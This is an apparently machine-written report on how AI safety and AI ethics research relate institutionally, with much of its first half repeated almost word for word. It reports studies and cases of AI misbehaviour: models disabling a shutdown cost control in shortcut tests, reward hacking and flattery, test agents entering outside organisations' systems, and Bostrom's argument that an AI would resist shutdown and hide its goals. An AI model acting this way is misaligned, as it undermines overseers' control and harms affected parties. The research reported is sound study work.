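# How long-term AI risk research and applied AI ethics should relate institutionally

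## The two fields and what it means to organise research

Two groups of researchers study the harm that artificial intelligence can do, and they mostly work apart. AI safety is research on preventing severe harm from AI systems, especially harm from advanced systems and from people losing control of them. AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, changes to work and gaps in accountability. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis. He would drop the usual labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect very powerful AI within years. Universities, funders, companies and governments determine, deliberately or by default, how much the two groups share conferences, money, students, teams and regulators.

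### An example from each field

Software that employers use to sort job applications can discriminate. The literature survey in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) lists an early case, reported by Dastin in 2018, in which an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's".

An audit is the standard way to look for such bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited fourteen large language models with a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they built four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model answered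 "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

Only pairs with two different answers can show bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the White-named candidate in 953 and the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. The thirteen later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-named candidates, which Gao and colleagues regard as no fairer. However, their claim of a reversal over time rests on a single 2023 model, and a bare language model giving one-word answers is quite different from a commercial hiring product.

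The example from AI safety is misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. In a simple case the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, because it had learned the wrong goal.

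The goal is harder to spot in a language model that can operate a computer, so researchers watch what the model does when a useful action is against the rules. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a cost control is about to end a training run. The official route is to save the work and request an extension, and the shortcut is to disable the control. The researchers based the shortcuts on the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may tend towards the same dangerous conduct.

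Each task came in eight versions that varied factors such as monitoring, the stakes, and whether the official route worked. Across 1,680 runs, the models took the shortcut 86 times, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues label the action without claiming to know its cause, and they do not infer that any model was planning against human interests. The total includes two versions in which the instructions allowed the shortcut, so the 5.1% figure is only roughly a rate of disobedience.

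The two studies use similar methods, since both teams changed one factor at a time and counted what the models did. Safety researchers also use the word "audit". *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for "hidden or unintended behaviors", a description that would fit bias in a résumé screener. But the hiring audit builds on decades of research into discrimination by human employers, whereas the shortcut test builds on a theory about what capable agents will tend to do. The harm the hiring audit measures would fall on identifiable applicants now. The shortcut test's tasks are deliberately low-stakes, and they matter largely for what they may indicate about more powerful systems.

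### Where the fields came from

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, say that both fields formed in the mid-2010s. They trace the fields' older roots to technology ethics, safety engineering, and science and technology studies (the social study of how technologies develop and affect people).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the terms of discussion on the safety side. He argued that a machine far more capable than people could have goals very different from theirs, would have reason to resist being switched off, and might hide its intentions until it was strong enough to prevail. Häggström still recommends the book to newcomers but warns that it predates the current generation of AI.

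Two years later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) turned worries of this kind into a list of engineering problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should not knock over a vase to clean faster (side effects) or cover up a mess to collect its reward (reward hacking). It should do what people want even though they can check only occasionally (scalable oversight), learn without trying things like putting a wet mop in a socket (safe exploration), and cope with a move from an office to a factory (distributional shift).

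Amodei and colleagues thought that one could discuss all this without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. They also listed privacy, fairness and transparency as neighbouring problems and expected "fruitful intersection" between these and their own work. One of the fairness papers they cited was about hiring by algorithm. The later separation of the fields was not part of this founding agenda.

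AI ethics has different origins from AI safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace it to critical theory, science and technology studies and applied ethics. They write that safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for older inequalities that a system has absorbed and now repeats at scale. The field grew faster as AI systems in use began to cause documented harm. Its two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018.

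This history is a poor guide to who does what in 2026. Safety researchers now test models that anyone can buy, as the shortcut study did. Bo and colleagues report that the field has broadened towards governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in response to its critics.

The two communities quarrelled in public in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its references included *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on large language models. The four researchers who wrote that paper rejected the campaign in a reply published on 31 March by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for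 synthetic media, but dismissed its talk of "powerful digital minds" as hype. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, for drawing attention away from exploited workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have. On 30 May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories of a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the harms people already felt needed attention too. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that the tension was older than the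 letters. They say the letters and the press coverage made it more visible and encouraged a picture of two camps that fits many of the people involved poorly.

### Five levels

In this report, a field is a body of research with its own questions, methods, venues, training and recognised experts. Fields have these things to different degrees. AI ethics has its own conferences, but AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively to itself, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Much of the newest AI safety work appears as preprints and blog posts. Researchers can also work in more than one field. Häggström, a mathematician by training, has tried to work in both AI ethics and AI safety.

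Because a field consists of several things, two fields can join in one respect and stay apart in another. Five levels are worth separating.

| Level | Joined | Apart |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | Both fields submit to the same conferences and review each other's papers | Each has its own conferences, journals or websites |
| Funding | One programme weighs proposals from both | Different donors, or separate budgets |
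| Training and hiring | Students learn both sets of methods and compete for the same posts | Separate courses, fellowships and job markets |
| Teams inside companies | One team tests a product for bias and for loss of control | Separate teams under separate managers |
| Official bodies | One regulator, institute or expert panel covers both | Each set of risks has its own |

The two fields can be joined at one level and separate at another. Most large machine-learning conferences accept papers from both, but when Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship at twelve conferences, they found that more than four in five collaborations stayed within one field. The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI brings both groups together, which is why Bo and colleagues recruited there for their survey of 93 researchers. Even in that sample, the technical researchers collaborated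 across disciplines less than the others did. The survey sorted people by discipline, not field, so it is indirect evidence about safety and ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the general pattern compartmentalised coexistence, in which groups share a venue but talk past each other.

The division between the fields does not match who funded or employed the researchers. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, worked on *Concrete Problems* with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, while three of his co-authors worked for Google. Google also employed Mitchell to oversee research on ethical AI. Google therefore paid for both kinds of work, but this is little evidence of whether the two groups ever tested a product together.

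The two fields' training routes are easier to tell apart. Most of the *AuditBench* team had come through MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program, which both bring newcomers into safety research. The hiring audit came from a university finance department.

Finally, official bodies can group topics differently from researchers, combining some that researchers separate and separating others. Hiring tools already have their own rules. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action discrimination claims against Workday, which makes screening software, to proceed. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, is a single review for policymakers that covers topics from both fields. It discusses misaligned goals, and its 2025 edition called for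 better evidence on deepfakes and manipulation, according to Bo and colleagues.

Saying that the fields should "work together" leaves most of the arrangements unspecified. A joint conference puts each paper before reviewers with different training, while a joint fund subjects both fields to one funder's judgement, which seems to me a much larger step.

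## The two fields and what it means to organise research

Two groups of researchers study the harm artificial intelligence can do, mostly separately. AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, with an emphasis on advanced systems and on people losing control of them. AI ethics research studies the moral and social effects of AI in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, changes to work and gaps in accountability. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis. He would drop the usual labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect very powerful AI within years. Universities, funders, companies and governments decide, deliberately or by default, how far the two groups share conferences, money, students, teams and regulators.

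### An example from each field

Software that employers use to sort job applications can discriminate. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites an early case that Dastin reported in 2018, in which an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's".

Researchers look for such bias with audits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited fourteen large language models using a method from labour economics, in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, the audit used four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether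 a candidate should get a phone interview.

Only pairs in which the two candidates received different answers can show bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the White-named candidate in 953 and the Black-named one in 443. That is a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. The thirteen later models showed either no significant gap or one favouring the Black-named candidate, by up to 3.01 points, which Gao and colleagues regard as no fairer. Their claim of a reversal over time rests on a single 2023 model, and a bare language model giving one-word answers is quite different from a commercial hiring product.

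The example from AI safety is misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a model acquiring goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. In one experiment that shows how this can happen, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin.

A wrong goal is harder to spot in a language model that can operate a computer, so researchers watch what the model does when a useful action is against the rules. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a cost control is about to end a training run. The model can take the official route of saving the work and requesting an extension, or the shortcut of disabling the shutdown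 control. The researchers drew on the theory of instrumental convergence to choose the shortcuts. Under this theory, staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may tend towards the same dangerous behaviour.

Each task came in eight versions that varied factors such as monitoring, the stakes, and whether the official route worked. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify what the models did without claiming to know why they did it, and they do not infer that any model was planning against human interests. The total includes two versions whose instructions allowed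 the shortcut, so 5.1% is only a rough measure of disobedience.

The two studies used similar laboratory methods, varying the conditions under tight control and counting what the models did. Safety researchers even use the word "audit". *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for "hidden or unintended behaviors", a description that would also fit bias in a résumé screener. But the hiring audit builds on two decades of experiments on discrimination by human employers, and the harm it measures would fall on job applicants now. The shortcut test comes from a theory about what capable agents will tend to do, and its deliberately low-stakes tasks matter largely for what they may indicate about more powerful systems.

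### Where the fields came from

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formation of both fields to the mid-2010s. It traces their older roots to technology ethics, safety engineering, and science and technology studies, the social study of how technologies come about and affect people.

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was an early landmark on the safety side. He argued that a machine far more capable than people could have goals very different from theirs, would have reason to resist shutdown, and might hide its intentions until it was strong enough to prevail. Häggström still recommends the book to newcomers but warns that it predates the current generation of AI.

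Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five engineering problems, illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should not knock over a vase to clean faster (side effects) or cover up a mess to collect its reward (reward hacking). It should respect people's wishes even when they can check its work only occasionally (scalable oversight), avoid learning through experiments such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and cope when it moves from an office to a factory (distributional shift).

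In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues wrote that one could discuss accidents in AI systems without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios invited imprecise speculation. They also listed privacy, fairness and transparency as neighbouring problems and expected "fruitful intersection" with them. One of the fairness papers they cited was about hiring by algorithm. Nothing in this early agenda required the two fields to separate as they later did.

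AI ethics has different origins, which Roytburg and Miller (2025) identify in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* as critical theory, science and technology studies and applied ethics. They write that a safety researcher often looks for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks for older inequalities that a system has absorbed and now repeats at scale. The field grew faster as AI systems in use began to cause documented harm. Its two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018.

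This history is a poor guide to who does what in 2026. Safety researchers now test commercial models, as the shortcut study did, and Bo and colleagues report that the field has responded to its critics by widening towards governance and the safety of whole systems.

The two communities quarrelled in public in the spring of 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, the signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's references included *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on large language models. The researchers who wrote that paper objected to the letter in a reply published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute. They supported some of the proposals, such as watermarks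 for synthetic media, but dismissed the talk of "powerful digital minds" as hype. They described longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, as a dangerous ideology that ignores exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The release added that the harms people already felt also needed attention. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point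 out that the tension was older than the letters, but that the letters and the press coverage made it more visible and fed a picture of two camps that fits many of the people involved badly.

### Five levels

In this report, a field is a body of research with its own questions, methods, venues, training and recognised experts. Fields have these things to different degrees. AI ethics has its own conferences, while AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively to itself (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*), and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. Researchers can also work in more than one field. Häggström, a mathematician by training, has tried to work in both AI ethics and AI safety.

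Because a field consists of several things, two fields can join in one respect and stay apart in another. Five levels are worth separating.

| Level | Joined | Apart |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | Both fields submit to the same conferences and review each other's papers | Each has its own conferences, journals or websites |
| Funding | One programme weighs proposals from both | Different donors, or separate budgets |
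| Training and hiring | Students learn both sets of methods and compete for the same posts | Separate courses, fellowships and job markets |
| Teams inside companies | One team tests a product for bias and for loss of control | Separate teams under separate managers |
| Official bodies | One regulator, institute or expert panel covers both | Each set of risks has its own |

The two fields can overlap at one level of organisation and stay separate at another. The large machine-learning conferences publish papers from both fields, yet when Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship at twelve conferences, they found that more than four in five collaborations stayed within one field. The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI also attracts both groups, so Bo and colleagues recruited most of the 93 researchers in their survey there. Even in that sample, the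 technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did, though the survey sorted people by discipline and so is only indirect evidence about safety and ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the general pattern compartmentalised coexistence, in which groups share a venue but talk past each other.

Funding and employment also cut across the two fields. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, worked on *Concrete Problems* with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, while three of his co-authors worked at Google. Google also employed Mitchell to oversee research on ethical AI. Google therefore paid for both kinds of work, but that doesn't show whether the two groups ever tested a product together.

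Researchers in the two fields can train in very different ways. Six of the eleven *AuditBench* authors list an affiliation with MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program, which bring newcomers into safety research, while the hiring audit came out of a university finance department.

Some official rules address only one field's concerns. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, is a single review for policymakers that covers concerns from both fields. It discusses misaligned goals, and according to Bo and colleagues, its 2025 edition called for better evidence on deepfakes and manipulation.

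Saying that the fields should "work together" leaves most of the question of how to organise them unanswered. A joint fund is a much larger step than a joint conference, because it subjects both fields to the judgement of one funder, whereas a conference exposes each paper to reviewers with different training.

### Four relations

Before a company releases an agent that screens job applicants and can change records in the company's systems, somebody should test it for discrimination, and somebody should test whether it takes forbidden shortcuts.

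If the fields had merged, the same people would run both kinds of test. They would have trained in both, and they would publish in one set of venues and apply to one set of funders. If the fields were separate but had standing links, two teams would do the work, each from its own field, under a permanent arrangement such as a yearly joint workshop or a rule that each team reviews the other's test plan. A standing link lasts even when the people who worked well together leave.

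A shared umbrella over distinct units would put both teams in one organisation, with one budget and one person who decides on the release, while each team kept its own experts and methods. Under full separation, each team would test and publish independently, and no one would combine their findings unless the company or a regulator did so.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a forced synthesis could dilute lines of inquiry worth pursuing independently, which is mainly a risk of mergers. Separation carries a different risk, because one team's change can alter what the other team measures. Gao and colleagues suspect something like this happened in their own results. They found a shift in hiring bias after 2023 that is consistent with changes in alignment training, the tuning developers use to make a model behave as they want, but did not test that explanation.

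These relations are institutional arrangements, and people can behave well or badly within any of them. Two units in the same umbrella organisation may never talk to each other. Researchers in separate fields can still practise what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, which means stating their disagreements openly while collaborating where they can. Such bridging may join problems, communities or worldviews, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for joining problems. This requires little institutional change, since two fields can work on a common problem without sharing a budget or a conference.

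Deciding which relation suits which level requires a standard of success. The most natural standard is harm prevented, but nobody can observe the disasters or the rejected job applications that better-organised research would have prevented. Other standards are the quality of the research, its influence on companies and governments, and who has a say in setting priorities. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers insisted in their 2023 reply that the people most affected by AI systems should have a say. These standards can conflict. For example, a merged field might present governments with a single position and so keep them from hearing a minority that was right. Most of the available evidence concerns things that are easier to count, such as joint papers, grants and press coverage, and joint papers could increase without any change in how an AI agent treats job applicants or its own shutdown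 controls.

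## What distinguishes long-term risk research from applied AI ethics

Whether AI safety and AI ethics should have separate conferences, budgets or regulators depends partly on how they differ. People have distinguished them by when the harm arrives, how severe and how certain it is, how capable the system is, and the researchers' goals and methods. None of these criteria separates the two fields cleanly, though some are much more useful than others.

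### Time and capability

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" separate applied AI ethics from long-term risk research by time. Häggström objects that forecasts have shortened too much for the labels to make sense. In 2020, a respected report by Ajeya Cotra gave a median estimate of about three decades until AI powerful enough to transform civilisation. By June 2024, when Häggström was writing, many estimates had fallen below ten years.

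The label "long-term" would be a poor one even if forecasts lengthened again. If time separated the two fields, a researcher studying how to contain a misbehaving agent would change fields whenever the forecasts changed, even while doing the same work.

"Near-term" is also a poor label for AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and that the label can make people who prioritise these problems sound short-sighted. Some critics of long-term thinking also take the future into account. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation. They reject a focus on artificial general intelligence and "longtermist abstractions", but write that AlgorithmWatch takes both long-term and current risks seriously.

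Capability is a better guide, because AI safety emphasizes advanced systems. But nobody can yet experiment on a machine far more capable than people, so safety researchers test existing models, often the same commercial ones that ethics researchers audit for discrimination. Capability therefore helps explain why researchers run a test, but it is much less useful for predicting which systems they test.

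### Four scales instead of one

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, proposed replacing the single line with four scales:

- Capabilities: from current AI systems to much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: from immediate effects on society to effects far in the future.
- Certainty: from well-understood problems to speculative ones.
- Extremity: from effects of any size to a focus on very large ones.

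They showed that writers had been switching between these scales without noticing. One guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) contrasted "immediate" challenges with "less certain" ones, which mixes time with certainty.

A project can score low on one scale and high on another. The placements below are rough judgements.

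| Project | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues | Current models | Immediate | High for the models' answers, lower for real hiring decisions | Serious for applicants, no threat to humanity |
| The shortcut test by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Current models | Mostly future | High for what the models did, low for what stronger ones would do | Trivial in the test, possibly extreme later |
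| A study of how data-hungry applications change privacy norms, a question Prunkl and Whittlestone raise | Current systems | Long-term | Low | Could affect whole societies |
| Bostrom's analysis of superintelligence | Far beyond current systems | Future and permanent | Low | Extreme |

The hiring audit and Bostrom's book differ on every scale, so the usual labels seem natural to anyone who argues from those two examples. The privacy study examines the long-term effects of today's technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected this combination, and it was where they did most of their own work. They also classified several research centres by the capabilities and impacts they studied. AI Now, in New York, concentrated on current systems and their immediate effects. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI studied mostly long-term effects, but of systems at every level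 of capability. These were impressions from 2020, and the centres' focus may have changed since.

Capabilities and impacts describe what someone studies, whereas certainty and extremity are more like reasons for choosing what to study. These reasons conflict because the most extreme harms tend to be the least understood. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety, said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this conflict may be a central cause of the split between those Seth Baum had called "presentists" and "futurists".

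Ng's objection has weakened since he made it in 2015. Researchers can now run experiments like the shortcut test, although they still have to argue that the results carry over to much more capable systems.

Arguing about dates can also hide the real disagreement. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and that this was a reason to doubt Bostrom's warning. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

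### Aims, methods and evidence

Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotypes in order to reject them. The stereotypical ethics researcher cares about social harms such as inequality and the mistreatment of workers, thinks their causes are social, and regards excitement about AI as hype. They hold developers responsible for what they build, and reject longtermism and effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available. The stereotypical safety researcher worries about human extinction, treats it as a technical problem, and thinks the excitement about AI is justified. They believe that competition and geopolitics leave developers only partly in control, and draw on longtermism and effective altruism.

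Many people do not fully hold either set of views. Someone can fear uncontrollable AI and also think AI companies have an undemocratic amount of power. People within each group disagree about whether intelligence is measurable and whether openly released models are dangerous. The stereotypes also leave out others, including security specialists, open-source developers and people who want AI to advance faster. Both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Both groups also support many of the same policies.

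Bristow and colleagues think some differences are real. The most basic is that safety researchers generally expect continued progress to produce autonomous agents that people cannot control, while ethics researchers generally see a negligible chance of this, or none, in the foreseeable future. The two groups also tend to differ in their values. Much safety work aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while much ethics work gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. This is an interpretation of the literature and the public debate, and a survey might find more variety.

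A disagreement about probability is a weak reason for having two fields. Two seismologists who disagree about the chance of a large earthquake still work in the same field. Differences in values do not neatly separate the fields either. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off could choose to work on existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), because a lasting tyranny might leave people worse off than anyone is now.

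It is hard to separate the two fields by method because AI ethics has no single method. Ratti (2025) notes in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that philosophy, human-computer interaction, political theory, computer science, the social sciences and law have all contributed to the field, and argues that it grew too suddenly to settle on its own questions, methods and good practices. The two fields also share some methods, as the hiring audit and the shortcut test showed.

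The fields differ over what counts as enough evidence. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers attach probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss those catastrophes without sound arguments. Both complaints have some merit. Documented cases are the best evidence about a harm that recurs, because researchers can count them and compare remedies. But it makes no sense to wait for documented cases of a catastrophe that could happen only once, so safety researchers have to rely more on theory and on small experiments whose relevance is disputable. A reviewer from either field could therefore reject good work from the other for lacking evidence that nobody could gather on that question.

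Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend evaluating particular risks separately from the politics of risk, which would remove one common confusion. Bristow and colleagues note that talk of extinction can help AI companies by making their products sound powerful. That is a good reason to examine who is making the argument and what they gain, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

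### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Severity seems to separate the two fields more clearly, since Häggström sums up AI safety as work on existential risk. In a 2023 CNN interview, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his concerns from those of Timnit Gebru, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, because hers were not "existentially serious".

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the usual view that an existential catastrophe from AI could come only from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system turning against people. She calls this view the decisive hypothesis. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but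 the total may do irreversible damage.

A local disturbance can spread through the connections between economic, political and military systems, and feedback can then make it larger. For example, a government expands AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. Beyond some threshold, even a modest shock can change how the whole system works.

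Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake material has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments of all kinds watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones have not appeared in large numbers. Each of these problems falls within the usual concerns of AI ethics or computer security, and none requires a superintelligence.

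The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely it is. She accepts that many social harms have no existential implications, but she leaves open how to set the critical threshold, so it is hard to tell which present harms do. Societies also repair damage, for example through courts and elections, and her model allows for temporary recoveries. A sceptic could reasonably ask how discrimination by a hiring tool would still affect humanity's prospects in several centuries. On her argument, severity is a poor way to separate the fields, because an existential catastrophe could have causes that either field studies. The argument does not show that any particular piece of ethics research makes such a catastrophe less likely.

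### Safety, alignment and machine ethics

Researchers also use "safety" more narrowly than the name of the field suggests. Kevin Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, defines the safety of an AI agent as its robustness against harmful malfunctions in the uses that its makers intend and can foresee. He counts discrimination as a harm, so a résumé screener that marked down women by mistake would be unsafe. A program that terrorists had built to attack infrastructure, and that worked perfectly, would be safe but unethical. Alignment is the broader idea that a system should meet some standard, which might be safety, morality, the law or the user's wishes, and these can conflict. Baum imagines robots that follow a perfect moral theory and abandon a family's weekly shopping to help the world's poorest people. Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines behave morally, which is different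 from studying what AI does to people. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, write that machine ethicists usually start from moral philosophy, and one of them has expressed Kant's ethics in formal logic. Alignment researchers see no agreement on a moral theory and rely more on human preferences and consensus.

### Three hard cases

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents being tested had entered the computer systems of outside organisations. This looks like an AI safety problem. Somebody has to find out whether each agent misunderstood the test's limits or ignored them, and what would have stopped it. That requires access to the model, its logs and the test environment.

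Yet on most of Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales the incidents belong with AI ethics, because existing systems caused immediate, known harm. The organisations harmed had also not agreed to take part in the test. Somebody has to decide who tells them, who pays for the damage, what to tell people whose data the agent could reach, and whether a company may run such tests without outside approval. Safety researchers working alone might build a better barrier and treat the victim as a source of data. If ethics researchers handled the case alone, they might win compensation for the victim, but the next, more capable model could still have the same tendency.

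Ordinary training can produce a chatbot that flatters people until they depend on it. Developers often reward a model for giving the answers human raters prefer, so if the raters like praise, the model learns to give it. A safety researcher would recognise this as reward hacking, like the cleaning robot covering up its mess. An ethics researcher would be more likely to see manipulation, and to ask which users are vulnerable and who profits from longer conversations. Kasirzadeh places manipulation among the social risks and warns that AI assistants, unlike older, static forms of influence, could keep up the pressure and adapt it to each person's responses.

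How to classify the chatbot depends partly on what the company wanted. If it wanted honest advice and got flattery, the chatbot has malfunctioned and is unsafe by Baum's definition. If the company wanted people to keep chatting, the chatbot works as designed, and testing for malfunctions would not reveal a problem. Safety researchers could therefore miss a harm that the company had chosen. Ethics researchers could make the opposite mistake and blame the company's business model for a fault in the training, since a charity that trained its chatbot on the same ratings could build the same flatterer.

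Automation could concentrate power even if every AI system worked as intended. Suppose companies replace most of their workers with AI, and the profits and political influence go to the few firms that own it. This seems to be a problem for AI ethics, which covers work, inequality and corporate power. But it might also be an existential catastrophe, even though everyone survived, if workers permanently lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

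Safety researchers who looked only for misaligned goals would miss this, because the systems would be doing what their owners wanted. Better alignment could even speed it up, since owners would hand more work to systems they trusted. Ethics researchers who recorded job losses company by company could miss when the change became irreversible. Neither field is the obvious one to study this problem, since labour economists, competition lawyers and political scientists have studied concentrated power for much longer.

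### When a difference justifies a separate field

An earlier paper, *To Each Technology Its Own Ethics* (Sætra and Danaher, 2022), argues that not every new technology needs its own branch of ethics. Computer ethics, data ethics, robot ethics, machine ethics and AI ethics overlap, and in Sætra and Danaher's view, more general branches of ethics often cover the issues well enough already. They argue that adding subfields blurs the boundaries between them, leads researchers to repeat one another's work, and causes people to overlook more fundamental ethical insights. Privacy, for instance, comes up in several subfields that hardly communicate. Sætra and Danaher propose arranging technology ethics as a hierarchy, so that researchers can draw on existing work in the general branches.

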